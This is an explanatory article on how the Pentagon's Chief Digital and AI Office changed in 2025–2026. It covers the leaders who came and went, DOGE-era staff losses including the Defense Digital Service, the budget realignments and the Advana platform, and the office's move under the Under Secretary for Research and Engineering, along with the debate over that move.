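# Leadership and restructuring of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, 2025–2026

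## What the office was in January 2025

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the US Defense Department office that spreads data, analytics and artificial intelligence (AI) tools through the military. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense under President Joe Biden, ordered its creation in December 2021, and it opened in February 2022. When the second Trump administration took over in January 2025, the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official, who runs the department day to day. Over the following two years, the office changed heads several times, moved down the hierarchy and was renamed the Super Intelligence Office.

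### Its work and origins

Craig Martell, the office's first permanent head, told a House subcommittee in March 2023 that its mission was to speed up the use of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". Much of the work he described in the CDAO's *Statement for the Record* (2023) concerned data more than AI. Military records sat in many separate systems, and dashboards and machine-learning models are of little use if the records behind them are incomplete or inconsistent. The main remedy was Advana, a shared platform where staff could find data from across the department and build their own analyses. Martell said it drew on more than 390 sources and had over 31,000 users. Ten months later, the Defense Innovation Board's *Building a DoD Data Economy* (2024) put the number of users at 111,000. The board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, got that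 figure from the office's own Advana team, and it counts registered accounts rather than regular users.

The office also placed data teams inside the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, and planned an experiment roughly every 90 days to try out software for commanders. Its Tradewind marketplace helped other parts of the department buy AI products. Because the office supplied services as well as setting rules, it needed other parts of the department to be willing to use them.

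Its main AI component was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The department founded the center in June 2018 under the chief information officer (CIO), who oversees networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The center's job was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Congress moved the center up the hierarchy before Hicks did, by having its director report to the deputy secretary instead of the CIO. It made this change in the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act, one of the yearly laws that set defense policy, according to a summary of the act on the forum GreaterWrong.

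In December 2021, Hicks decided to merge existing organizations into the new office. It would succeed JAIC and supervise the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists, founded in 2015, that handled urgent software problems. Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021) reported that the office would also absorb the chief data officer's organization "in one form or another", since Hicks had not yet settled the details. A second memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), moved Advana to the office from the comptroller, the department's chief financial officer. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability* reported that by June 2022 JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the chief data office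 no longer operated independently. The Defense Innovation Board also counted the team behind Maven, a program for applying AI to battlefield data, among the units that went into the CDAO.

### Its powers, and why the reporting line mattered

The office's charter was two months old in January 2025. Hicks had signed it on 18 November 2024 as a department directive, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). Under the directive, the head of the CDAO wrote department-wide policy on data and AI, developed methods for testing AI systems, and served as both chief data officer and chief AI officer. The head also had the powers of an agency head for some purchases. This combination was unusual because elsewhere in the Pentagon, separate under secretaries handle policy, research and engineering, and acquisition and sustainment.

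In the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks left Research and Engineering in charge of AI policy from basic research through developmental prototyping and put the CDAO in charge from operational prototypes to use in the field. Acquisition and Sustainment still led the department's dealings with industry. In the stages it oversaw, though, the CDAO could write the policy on assuring that AI systems work, build the tools for testing them and buy the products.

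The office's head could not give orders to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Under the charter, any policy that assigned them work had to go through the civilian secretaries of the military departments, after coordination with the Pentagon's other senior officials. The head advised the CIO on information technology budgets, but the CIO certified them. If a service preferred its own data platform to Advana, the CDAO needed someone with authority over both sides, which in practice meant the deputy secretary.

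Congress had also expanded the deputy secretary's role through *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1513* (2022), part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2023. It directed the deputy to choose priority data and AI projects, decide who would carry them out and who would fund them, and hold the services and commands accountable for making their data available. An office that reports to the deputy can take a stalled request or a threatened budget line directly to the person who decides, without first having to persuade an under secretary whose other programs compete for the same money.

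Rank also affects how seriously others take an office. After the CDAO lost its direct reporting line in August 2025, Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force lieutenant general who first directed JAIC, said "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." The Congressional Research Service cites that remark alongside the case of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Senior defense officials reportedly thought that reporting to Research and Engineering had "impeded its influence", and in the fiscal 2024 act Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The parallel is suggestive, but it rests on officials' opinions of their own position, and the unit did not run a platform like Advana.

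The Defense Innovation Board, looking at data, reached a similar view and recommended that data and AI chiefs throughout the department work closely with their organization's chief information officer or chief technology officer but not report to either. The board wrote this mainly for the services and commands, but it has some bearing on the CDAO because the under secretary for Research and Engineering is also the department's chief technology officer.

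Yet access to the deputy secretary, though valuable, did not by itself make the rest of the Pentagon cooperate. In January 2024 the CDAO had a direct line to Hicks, who had created the office and plainly wanted it to succeed. The board still found that the office's authority over data was unclear and that many people in the department took it for an AI office with no wider responsibility for data. Hicks had issued her orders on data sharing in 2021, but more than two years passed before she began routine reviews of senior officials using data from across the department.

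### What the law fixed and what a memo could change

Congress had legislated about the office nearly every year but had left most of its organization to the department. The basic provision, section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act, required the secretary of defense to designate a senior official to coordinate work on AI and machine learning, with duties that included a strategic plan, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018). In December 2022, *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022) rewrote the part of section 238 on organization. The secretary must now assign AI responsibilities to various officials, including the under secretaries for research and for acquisition and at least one person in each military department. The new text does not specify whom the senior AI official reports to.

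For a while, the law restricted the chief data officer's position more tightly. The fiscal 2020 act put the post under the CIO, as Inside Defense's *Congress shifts chief data officer away from CMO's office* reported at the time. Section 903 gave the data officer the main responsibility for common, usable data sets across the department and access to all its data, but subsection (b)(3) required the officer to report through the CIO. Hicks's memos therefore "operationally aligned" the data officer with the CDAO while leaving the formal reporting line unchanged. Hicks also asked the CDAO to draft legislation to remove the requirement, and Congress repealed subsection (b)(3) in the same section 212. By January 2024, the two posts were functionally identical, according to the Defense Innovation Board. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 account quotes the old requirement without mentioning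 the repeal, so a reader could easily think it still applied.

Other provisions gave the official powers without specifying their place in the hierarchy. Section 212 passed JAIC's purchasing authority to the senior AI official. A year later, in *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023), Congress allowed the head of the CDAO to access and control any data that the services, commands and defense agencies collect or use. It also made the head chair of a governing council on data and AI, which must meet at least twice a year. The under secretary for research sits on that council. If the CDAO moved under that under secretary, its head could still legally chair the council, though having their own boss as a member would be awkward.

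The rest depended on decisions within the department. Hicks had merged the offices, moved Advana and set the reporting line by memo. The 2024 charter replaced those memos and the 2018 memo that founded JAIC. A later deputy secretary could revise the charter, as long as someone still carried out the duties set by statute.

The documents differ on the reporting line. Under Hicks's 2021 memo, the head of the office reported to the deputy secretary and, through the deputy, to the secretary. In the Department of Defense charter, the head "reports directly to the Secretary of Defense". Practice seems to have followed the older wording. The Congressional Research Service and DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* both describe the office as reporting directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025.

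### Structure and leadership

The best picture of the office at the start of the new administration is an official chart of 13 February 2025, the Department of Defense's *CDAO Organizational Structure* (2025). At the top, with the head, are a principal deputy, an executive director and a chief of staff. Three further deputies divide much of the work:

- The deputy for policy has staff for governance, strategy, international engagement and responsible AI.
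- The deputy for scaled capabilities has the large shared products, with one principal director for enterprise platforms and another for mission analytics.
- The deputy for acquisition and assurance has the staff who manage purchases and those who check that AI systems work as they should.

Alongside these deputies, the chart shows an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, whose task was to get new AI tools into use quickly, an accelerator for command-and-control software, a chief technology officer and a chief product officer. The old digital service remains under the name "Defense Digital Services". Business operations, including human resources and budgeting, have their own director. Assurance and purchasing share a deputy, which should make it easier to write tests into contracts but also makes the same person responsible for buying quickly and checking carefully. The chart lists posts without names,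 so it doesn't show how many were filled.

The office had already changed leaders more than once. John Sherman, then the department's CIO, served as acting head from 1 February 2022. Martell, a former machine learning professor who had also led technical teams at large technology companies, succeeded Sherman that year. Martell testified to arriving in June 2022, but DefenseScoop reporter Brandi Vincent dates the tenure from April 2022 to April 2024. Radha Plumb took over on 8 April 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Radha Plumb named new Pentagon CDAO as Martell exits in April*. Plumb had been deputy under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, had earlier worked at Google and the National Security Council, and stayed until the Biden administration ended in January 2025.

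### Problems on record before 2025

The staff were unhappy early on. In a 2023 survey, they rated the office's leadership at −17 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to slides that reached the press and were described in DefenseScoop's *CDAO leadership responds to extremely low rating from personnel* (2023). That June, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cyber and technology asked Martell for a briefing. In their letter, summarized in WisPolitics' *U.S. Reps. Gallagher, Khanna* (2023), they expressed concern that the CDAO had the lowest workforce score in the department. Several teams with different habits had lost their independence about a year before the survey, which may explain part of the result, though the question was about leaders. Martell also worked from the West Coast, which did not help, and the Defense Innovation Board thought the job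 required a presence at the Pentagon.

Hicks had asked for a draft charter for the office by June 2022 but did not sign one until November 2024. That same month, the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that delays in issuing the office's founding documents had left its responsibilities unclear to the rest of the department.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills, and so could not forecast how many AI workers it would need. The problem was department-wide, but two of the report's three recommendations were for the CDAO, which was to assign responsibility for the remaining steps and set a timeline for them. In August 2024 the department replied that the work might finish as late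 as March 2027. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 221*, Congress required the appointment of a civilian official by 30 April 2025 to define and identify the AI workforce.

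## Douglas Matty's appointment, staff departures and budget cuts, January to July 2025

### From Palmieri to Matty

After Radha Plumb left in January 2025, Margie Palmieri, the CDAO's principal deputy, ran the office until the new administration chose a permanent head. Palmieri had been second-in-command since early 2022 and had filled in as acting head before. She had earlier set up and led the Navy Digital Warfare Office, according to DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub*.

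In March, Palmieri, the CDAO's temporary head, emailed colleagues about staffing changes, which DefenseScoop reported in *Internal email highlights how CDAO is responding to DOGE-inspired workforce reduction campaign*. Chris Skaluba, the executive director, and Amy Schafer, the chief of staff, would leave in early April after about a year in their posts. Andy Mapes would take on both their duties, and Danny Holtzman, who had been covering acquisition and assurance, would become acting principal deputy. Palmieri reported to Steve Feinberg, who was in his first weeks as deputy secretary and, she wrote, still getting up to speed on a revision of the fiscal 2026 budget plan.

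Douglas Matty, who had spent 30 years as an Army officer, took over in April. DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO* outlines his career. Matty founded the Army AI Integration Center, part of the command responsible for modernizing the Army, and led it from 2020 to 2022. He had also been deputy director of the Army's AI task force, taught mathematics, worked as an operations research analyst at Army headquarters and served on the staff of the US commander in Iraq. He had a doctorate in engineering systems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The CDAO could not give orders to the services, so his experience building an AI organization inside one of them was plausibly an advantage, but he stayed less than a year.

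On 8 May Matty set out his priorities before the House subcommittee that oversees military cyber and technology programs. According to a summary in Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that covers congressional hearings, he wanted to enable, speed up and scale digital tools through common standards, infrastructure investment and recruiting skilled people. He told members that the Defense Innovation Unit focused on fast contracting while the CDAO made sure systems could scale. He said the department's effort to connect data from all the services for commanders was on course to succeed. He also described "AI at echelon", tools that units in the field can still use when they lose contact with central networks. On the law of war, he cited the department's legal, ethical and technical safeguards and a council of 16 nations on military AI.

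Recruitment was hard to reconcile with a hiring freeze. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had co-signed the 2023 letter about the CDAO's low staff ratings, but this time he asked about MIT and cuts to federal research funding. The newsletter's summary includes no question about the departures from the office that the press had reported that week. Some new work went ahead, and by mid-July the CDAO had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But when news came that summer that Palmieri would leave, DefenseScoop noted that the office's new leaders had not yet made their vision public.

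### How the department cut civilian staff

The department wanted to shrink its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent, or roughly 50,000 to 60,000 people. The cuts were part of a government-wide campaign that President Donald Trump had ordered and that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, helped to carry out. In March a senior defense official described three measures to reporters, according to Olay's *Official*, an article from the department's own news service:

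- **Deferred resignation.** Employees agreed to resign and stayed on full pay until 30 September 2025. The government's personnel agency made the offer on 28 January, and the department made a similar one of its own in April.
- **Dismissal of probationary employees.** These are mostly people still in a trial period after being hired or promoted. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Set to Fire 5,400 Staff Next Week of 55,000 at Risk* (2025) reported the department's plan in February to begin with 5,400 of them.
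- **A hiring pause.** The department had been taking on about 6,000 civilians a month, so ordinary retirements and job changes would reduce numbers once it stopped.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo, *Immediate Civilian Hiring Freeze for Alignment With National Defense Priorities*, barred new civilian employees from starting work on or after 2 March unless he approved an exemption. Offices also could not avoid the freeze by giving vacant jobs to contractors. Palmieri told her staff that later guidance gave the CDAO more room to ask for exemptions.

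GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) gives the final numbers. The department approved about 53,200 of more than 70,000 applications for deferred resignation, and 46,229 people had left under the two offers by the end of 2025. It hired 33,781 civilians that year, about 59,500 fewer than usual. It dismissed only about 1,573 probationary employees, slightly fewer than the yearly average since 2016, partly because of lawsuits. Total civilian employment fell 9.9 percent, from 793,155 to 714,780, which was more than the department had planned to cut.

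People who took deferred resignation stayed on the payroll for months after they stopped working. The department's civilian headcount fell by only about half a percent a month through the summer, then by 5.3 percent in September. A July 2025 headcount would therefore have understated how many people had already stopped work. Refilling the jobs was also difficult, because in February the department had told its components that it expected them to delete the position of anyone who left under the government-wide offer, although the components disagreed about how to apply this.

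### Who left the CDAO

By early May current and former officials were describing an exodus to reporter Brandi Vincent, whose account is DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. Among those who had left were:

- Garrett Berntsen, deputy for mission analytics
- Bonnie Evangelista, acting deputy for acquisition and assurance
- Jock Padgett, deputy for the work on command-and-control software
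- Matt Strohmeyer, who led the Global Information Dominance Experiments, the regular trials of software for commanders
- Jennifer Hay, director of the Defense Digital Service, and her team

The office had not publicly named successors to any of them, or to the heads of algorithmic warfare and the Advana platform. One official called the organization "clearly in crisis" and said that people were leaving both through the administration's programs and by choice. A defense official was more positive, telling DefenseScoop that many of the personnel changes were improvements that matched people to functions, and that the departures showed how highly the private sector valued the CDAO's staff. That may be true of the individuals, but it does not explain who would do their jobs.

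Uncertainty about the office's future probably made it harder to keep staff. In late April and early May, DOGE officials phoned current and former staff to ask about the CDAO's leadership, culture and organizational problems. Several officials also said that government leaders were considering merging the CDAO with other organizations, including the Defense Innovation Unit. In August the department moved the office under Research and Engineering.

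Palmieri also left that month. Palmieri, Skaluba and Schafer, who had held the three posts directly below the office's head at the start of the year, had all gone by then.

The total number of departures is much harder to establish. Spokespeople repeatedly declined to say how many CDAO employees had taken deferred resignation or how many were on probation. Palmieri's March email shows that the office had dismissed no probationary employees by then. The only later figure is in Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform*, which reported that the CDAO had lost two top architects and supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". The article is about Advana, however, so the figure could refer to the team behind the platform rather than the whole office. An unnamed defense official quoted there put turnover at "close to what, 60 percent?", which sounds more like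 an estimate than a count. Without a starting headcount, outsiders cannot convert the percentage into a number of people. It is also unclear how many of those who left were AI specialists, since the department had not finished identifying its AI workforce.

### The Defense Digital Service

By April 2025, the Defense Digital Service, the CDAO's team for urgent software problems, had 14 people. Its technologists had built tools for the withdrawal from Afghanistan and databases for sending aid to Ukraine, and ran programs that invite outside hackers to look for flaws in military systems.

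The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*, drawing on a Politico report, said that Hay and 11 colleagues took deferred resignation. SOFX's *Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as Entire Staff Resigns* (2025) added that the other two staff members were also leaving and that the unit would close by 1 May. The department as a whole approved deferred resignations for about 7 percent of its civilian staff.

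Hay said the team, a small group of engineers already inside the Pentagon, had expected DOGE to include it in plans to automate the department's work with AI. She told Politico that the team had held on for so long because "we thought we were going to be called in." DOGE left the team out, and Hay concluded that "either we die quickly or we die slowly." Another member told The Hill that the hiring freeze, the end of remote work and limits on travel had made the job impossible. All the employees Politico interviewed said they would have stayed if not for DOGE. *Hacking the Pentagon*, Summercon's listing for a later talk by Hay, says she resigned in protest. The resignations were formally voluntary, but the staff plainly saw them as a response to how the administration had treated the unit.

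The service had struggled to fill its posts in recent years, and a 2024 audit found that earlier directors had issued waivers for technology tools without authority. These problems may have made the unit easier to ignore, but they hardly explain why everyone left within a few weeks.

The department said the CDAO would absorb the Defense Digital Service's functions. The service was already part of the CDAO, so its work would go to colleagues in an office that was also losing staff. Hay confirmed that most active projects had moved to other parts of the department, but one departing employee said that work on countering enemy drones and recruiting technologists would stop. Both accounts could be right, since Hay did not say that all projects had moved. From 1 May, a notice on the service's website sent visitors to the CDAO's page about the digital service "function".

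### Money cut and money moved

The fiscal 2026 budget papers, published in June 2025, also showed that the CDAO had abolished its chief technology officer post and the directorate under it, which "no longer exists or manages resources". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* reported that the directorate had an allocation of more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. A CDAO official said the decision would have "minimal mission impact" because each of the other directorates had strong technical staff, but would not say where the abolished directorate's people, duties and investments had gone.

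The budget tables suggest that the $340 million was moved to another budget line rather than cut. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025), which lists research and development money line by line, shows $340.9 million for the CDAO's main development line in fiscal 2024, almost certainly the source of the figure. That line drops to almost nothing in 2026, while a new and slightly larger one appears elsewhere in the budget.

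| Budget line ($ millions) | 2024 actual | 2025 enacted | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO demonstration and validation | 340.9 | 383.0 | 9.2 |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | none | none | 402.8 |
| CDAO Activities (mainly responsible AI) | 13.0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Joint command and control, led by the CDAO | 359.1 | 301.3 | 297.8 |

The new line combines earlier programs under the CDAO's leadership, with Advana as the largest part, according to *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities*, a summary by HigherGov, a company that tracks federal spending. It also pays for analytics teams, a secure unclassified network and the department's Analysis Working Group. The working group's old line of $5.2 million disappears in 2026, so some of the new line's apparent growth is money moved from other lines. HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* identifies the CDAO as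 the lead for the command-and-control line. Together, the four lines are nearly flat, rising from about $694 million in 2025 to $710 million in the 2026 request.

Funding for responsible AI is harder to trace. It had paid for tools to check that AI systems are safe and reliable, and for deliberately trying to make advanced models fail. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* describes this work as consolidated and realigned. The funding may have moved to the old development line, because the $9.2 million left there is close to the $9.3 million that disappeared, but similar totals do not prove it. A separate CDAO intelligence line, worth $45.3 million in fiscal 2024, had already disappeared by 2025.

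The largest increase went to Alpha-1, an AI and autonomy program, whose funding grew from $53.3 million to a requested $441.8 million, plus $140.7 million from a separate spending bill. HigherGov's *Alpha 1 Development Activities* attributes much of the growth to a project in which the CDAO is one of several partner agencies, so the money should not simply be added to the CDAO's budget.

Abolishing the directorate looks mainly like a reorganization of the research budget, with little sign of a large saving. However, these tables leave out operating funds, and Congress could still change the request. The tables partly support the official's claim, because most of the work kept its funding. The official also said that the remaining directorates had enough technical staff, but those staff were leaving and the office gave no numbers to support the claim.

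### What the cuts did to Advana

In June 2024, before the new administration took office, the CDAO paused development of the Advana platform to strengthen its architecture and improve its interface because so many people had joined. It planned to split Advana into one part for urgent and often classified military needs and another for business records. The parts would stay connected so that commanders could still see supply data. The CDAO also proposed a 10-year contract arrangement worth up to $15 billion to bring in more companies alongside Booz Allen Hamilton, the main contractor.

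In February 2025 a senior official still wanted to make Advana a program of record, which would have given it a regular place in the budget. Cuts followed, and current and former officials told Defense One that losing the two architects and their supporting staff had left too few people to carry out the upgrades. The schedule slipped repeatedly, and in the summer the department put the $15 billion plan on hold.

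A few experts can matter this much because the department cannot use a finished product as soon as it buys it. Staff have to check the security of the software and hardware, and adding a single source of data to train an AI tool can take months of review. They also need to know where to find data across dozens of commands and agencies that keep their records differently. A replacement would need time to learn all this.

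Accounts of the contractor cuts conflict. One defense official described an 80 percent reduction in contracted staff. In April the department cancelled consulting contracts it considered duplicative, including at least one with Booz Allen, and two officials said this reduced the company's support for Advana. A person familiar with the matter disagreed and attributed any reductions to normal contract transitions unrelated to DOGE. Booz Allen's Advana contract was still set to run until early 2027.

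Officials warned that commands were again keeping data to themselves and that, in isolated cases, staff had gone back to phone calls and emails for information they used to find on the Advana platform. A defense official replied that "claims of dysfunction are unfounded". The critics were anonymous and some had left the department, so their predictions of collapse deserve caution. The stalled contract plan is firmer evidence of problems. The administration had asked Congress for money to modernize Advana and bring in more vendors while the plan for hiring them was on hold. The CDAO's website promised more information on "the Advana way ahead", but fuller details of the platform's future came only in 2026, with the War Data Platform.

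### What auditors found about the staff cuts

Before the department reduces its civilian workforce, the law requires it to analyze the likely effects, including those on workload, readiness and cost. Personnel officials told GAO that the requirement applied to deferred resignations but not to the hiring freeze or the dismissal of probationary employees. GAO examined 12 parts of the department closely and found that they had done some analysis, mostly to justify keeping particular employees, but had not consistently covered all the effects named in the law. Instructions for the government-wide resignation offer did not mention the requirement. For the second offer, Hegseth wanted exemptions to be rare, and some organizations responded by requesting fewer.

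The speed of the process also caused errors. Employees could apply for the first offer by replying "Resign" to an email, and officials said some questions and automatic out-of-office replies may have been counted as applications. In the Army, about 550 people said they had never meant to apply.

Officials in eight of the 12 organizations reported benefits, such as a better-organized workforce, and nine reported problems, including strained capacity and lost institutional knowledge. The department had no plan to collect lessons from the experience but agreed to GAO's recommendation to make one.

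The CDAO was not among the 12, nor among the 14 organizations that GAO examined for earlier cuts. The audit therefore cannot show whether anyone weighed the consequences before the CDAO's staff left, though officials described a loss of institutional knowledge at Advana. Congress has since extended the requirement to reductions of 50 or more employees made outside the normal budget process. The Defense Digital Service, with 14 people, would have been too small to trigger it on its own.

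## The move under Research and Engineering, August to December 2025

### Feinberg's memo

On 14 August 2025, the month Palmieri left, Feinberg ended the CDAO's direct reporting line to the deputy secretary. In a memo to senior Pentagon officials, combatant commanders and the directors of defense agencies, he gave Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, "authority, direction, and control" over the office. This standard Pentagon phrase meant that Michael could now set the CDAO's priorities and that its head answered to him. The CDAO (2025) announced six days later that the change had taken effect immediately.

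DefenseScoop obtained a copy of the memo and published the fullest account of it. Feinberg wanted a single official, the department's chief technology officer (Michael's second title), to be responsible for AI strategy, development and implementation, so that new tools would reach users sooner. He also wanted closer ties between AI research, engineering and operational use. He wanted to settle who would maintain and fund the large shared AI platforms in the long term, which was pressing because the plan to rebuild Advana had stalled. Finally, he wanted to simplify management and oversight without changing the office's legal duties.

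A defense official said the CDAO would keep performing all those duties during the transition. Feinberg had little choice, because Congress had written several of them into law, including the head's access to the department's data. The office's charter, which was easier to change than the law, still described the head as reporting directly to the secretary of defense, which was no longer true.

Feinberg gave Michael's office three main tasks:

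- Within 60 days, by 13 October, it had to deliver an AI strategy for the whole department, in line with the White House's AI Action Plan of that summer. The strategy had to define measurable results, start projects with individuals accountable for them, and fit the systems through which the department sets requirements and assigns money.
- Within 120 days, by 12 December, it had to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter.
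- Also within 120 days, it had to recommend a future for Advana and for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield data for command and targeting. The plan had to cover who should run the platforms, what any transfer would involve, the cost of keeping them going, the authorities needed and the milestones for full operation.

Press accounts differ on the deadline for the charter. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* gave it as three months, while DefenseScoop reported 120 days. Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, also reported 120 days, but may have taken the figure from DefenseScoop. The 120-day deadline is more likely because DefenseScoop was working from a copy of the memo.

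The CDAO had to supply Michael's office with data, cost estimates and workforce information, so it was helping to prepare a decision on whether it would keep its two best-known platforms. Acquisition and Sustainment, which leads on buying and maintaining equipment, had to contribute its expertise. Feinberg, the deputy secretary, would still follow the work through monthly updates from Michael. The department released its AI strategy in January 2026, about three months after the deadline, although Michael may have given Feinberg a version earlier.

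### Emil Michael and his office

Michael had been in the job for less than three months, having taken office on 20 May 2025, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025). He had been a senior executive at Uber and had invested in and advised start-ups. He had a law degree from Stanford and had earlier worked at the Pentagon as a special assistant to Defense Secretary Robert Gates. In his written testimony to the Senate, he called for more realistic requirements, quicker contracts and more work for small, innovative companies. He also thought private companies should bear more of the risk when their own projects failed.

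His office leads the department's research and engineering in fields including AI, autonomous systems, quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Some of this work is years away from use in the field. The CDAO also did some development, but it ran platforms on which tens of thousands of people already had accounts. Much of the argument about the move was over whether such an office belonged in a research organization.

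### The argument over a demotion

Jack Shanahan, JAIC's first director, thought the move signaled that AI was not a priority, whatever Feinberg intended. He told Breaking Defense that the reorganization would have made more sense if the department had been much further along in adopting AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, thought success would depend on whether AI had already reached "escape velocity" in the services, so that they no longer needed a powerful central office to push it. He doubted that it had, because the Pentagon had been too slow to expand its use of AI.

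One former official, who spoke anonymously, was more hopeful. The official said that every service now had its own AI organization and that private companies were making AI a routine part of their business. If the move meant the Pentagon was doing the same, the official thought that was "great", but found it hard to reconcile putting AI under research and development with the need to get it into use quickly. The hopeful view depends on Horowitz's condition that AI was already well established in the services, and neither Horowitz nor the official gave figures on the services' progress.

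The critics also expected the move to slow decisions. A week after the memo, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the CDAO's policies and products would have to go through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which had held AI back before. They pointed out that the department had created the CDAO as an equal of Research and Engineering so that promising prototypes would reach users instead of stalling.

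Their main example was the command-and-control program that connects data from all the services for commanders. Under the CDAO's leadership, military users worked directly with technical experts and senior Pentagon leaders. The program had a basic working version within 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. This is good evidence that the old arrangement could produce results quickly, but weaker evidence that the reporting line was the reason, because the involvement of users and senior leaders' personal attention may have mattered just as much. Plumb, who had run the CDAO until January, also had reason to think well of its record. In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress limited the program's funds until the secretary provided a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress.

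The department replied that the move "will not create additional review layers or bureaucratic processes". The move did add a level between the CDAO's head and the deputy secretary. Michael could avoid adding a review of every decision by letting the office act on its own, but the official who made the promise did not explain how the department would keep it.

The department's better argument for the move concerned the link between research and fielding. Under Hicks's 2022 division of work, Research and Engineering handed AI projects to the CDAO, an organization of equal rank, at the prototype stage. If the two disagreed about when a project was ready or who should pay for it, only the deputy secretary had authority over both. After the move, Michael oversaw both and could settle such disputes himself.

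Plumb and Horowitz feared the opposite effect, that the Pentagon would treat proven tools as experiments. Their examples were drafting contracts, which AI can do in hours instead of weeks, and predicting maintenance problems, which it already did for some Air Force equipment. They warned that a shrinking department could end up with too few people to work in the old way and without the AI tools it needed to change. Shanahan's narrower concern was the CDAO's ties to the combatant commands, which had tested and used its products. Feinberg's memo did not cover what would happen to those ties.

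By December, Michael's plans for the office were clearer. *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) reported that he planned to put commercial AI tools in front of some or all of the department's 3 million users within days or weeks. Michael said AI had been harder for consumers to get when the CDAO was founded. Now that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, he wanted the office to build closer relationships with them and push their products into use. He planned to apply the tools to office work, intelligence analysis and warfighting tasks such as logistics and planning. The CDAO would provide training and send engineers to work alongside users.

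Within days the department opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The critics' fear that the department would treat AI as a research project therefore looks mistaken. The launch does not show whether the new reporting line made anything faster, because the CDAO had signed its contracts with all four companies by mid-July, before the move.

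Andy Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, gave the fullest reply to the critics in May 2026, in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Mapes acknowledged the concern about moving AI down the hierarchy but said, "if anything, I think it's made it more prominent". He offered three kinds of evidence:

- The CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering tools.
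- Michael had cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six and kept AI on it, which Mapes considered a stronger signal than the old arrangement had sent.
- Projects were under way. GenAI.mil was running, and the office had asked companies for proposals for Swarm Forge, a project on teamwork between people and machines.

Sharing a business office is a saving, though probably a modest one. The list of priorities weakens Shanahan's argument about signals, since military staff can see that AI stayed on it when eight other areas did not. But the claim of greater speed needs a comparison of how long projects took before and after August 2025, which Mapes did not make. Mapes was also defending a reorganization by his own superiors.

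The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress without taking sides on policy, called the move "an effective demotion", and as a description of rank that is hard to dispute. The service reported the arguments about the move's practical effects without deciding between them, and suggested that Congress could ask the head of GAO to study how different reporting structures affect the department's ability to field AI.

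### Congress and the reporting line

The Congressional Research Service also suggested that Congress consider giving the CDAO the same reporting arrangement as the Defense Innovation Unit, which would reverse the move. Section 913 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the unit's director to "report directly to the Secretary without intervening authority". A deputy secretary cannot override a statute by memo, so the unit's director had a legal protection that the CDAO's head lacked.

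Congress does not appear to have taken up the suggestion in the fiscal 2026 act, which it passed in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no provision on the CDAO's reporting line, but it covers only selected parts of the law. Congress instead ordered the creation of a team to set standards for assessing AI models and a task force to create isolated computing environments for experiments.

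Congress also ordered a steering committee on the future of AI. Vincent reported that, under the final compromise between the House and Senate, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would chair it jointly, and the CDAO's head and the under secretary for research would both be members. The seat was useful to the CDAO's head, but it was much less than a direct reporting line to the deputy secretary.

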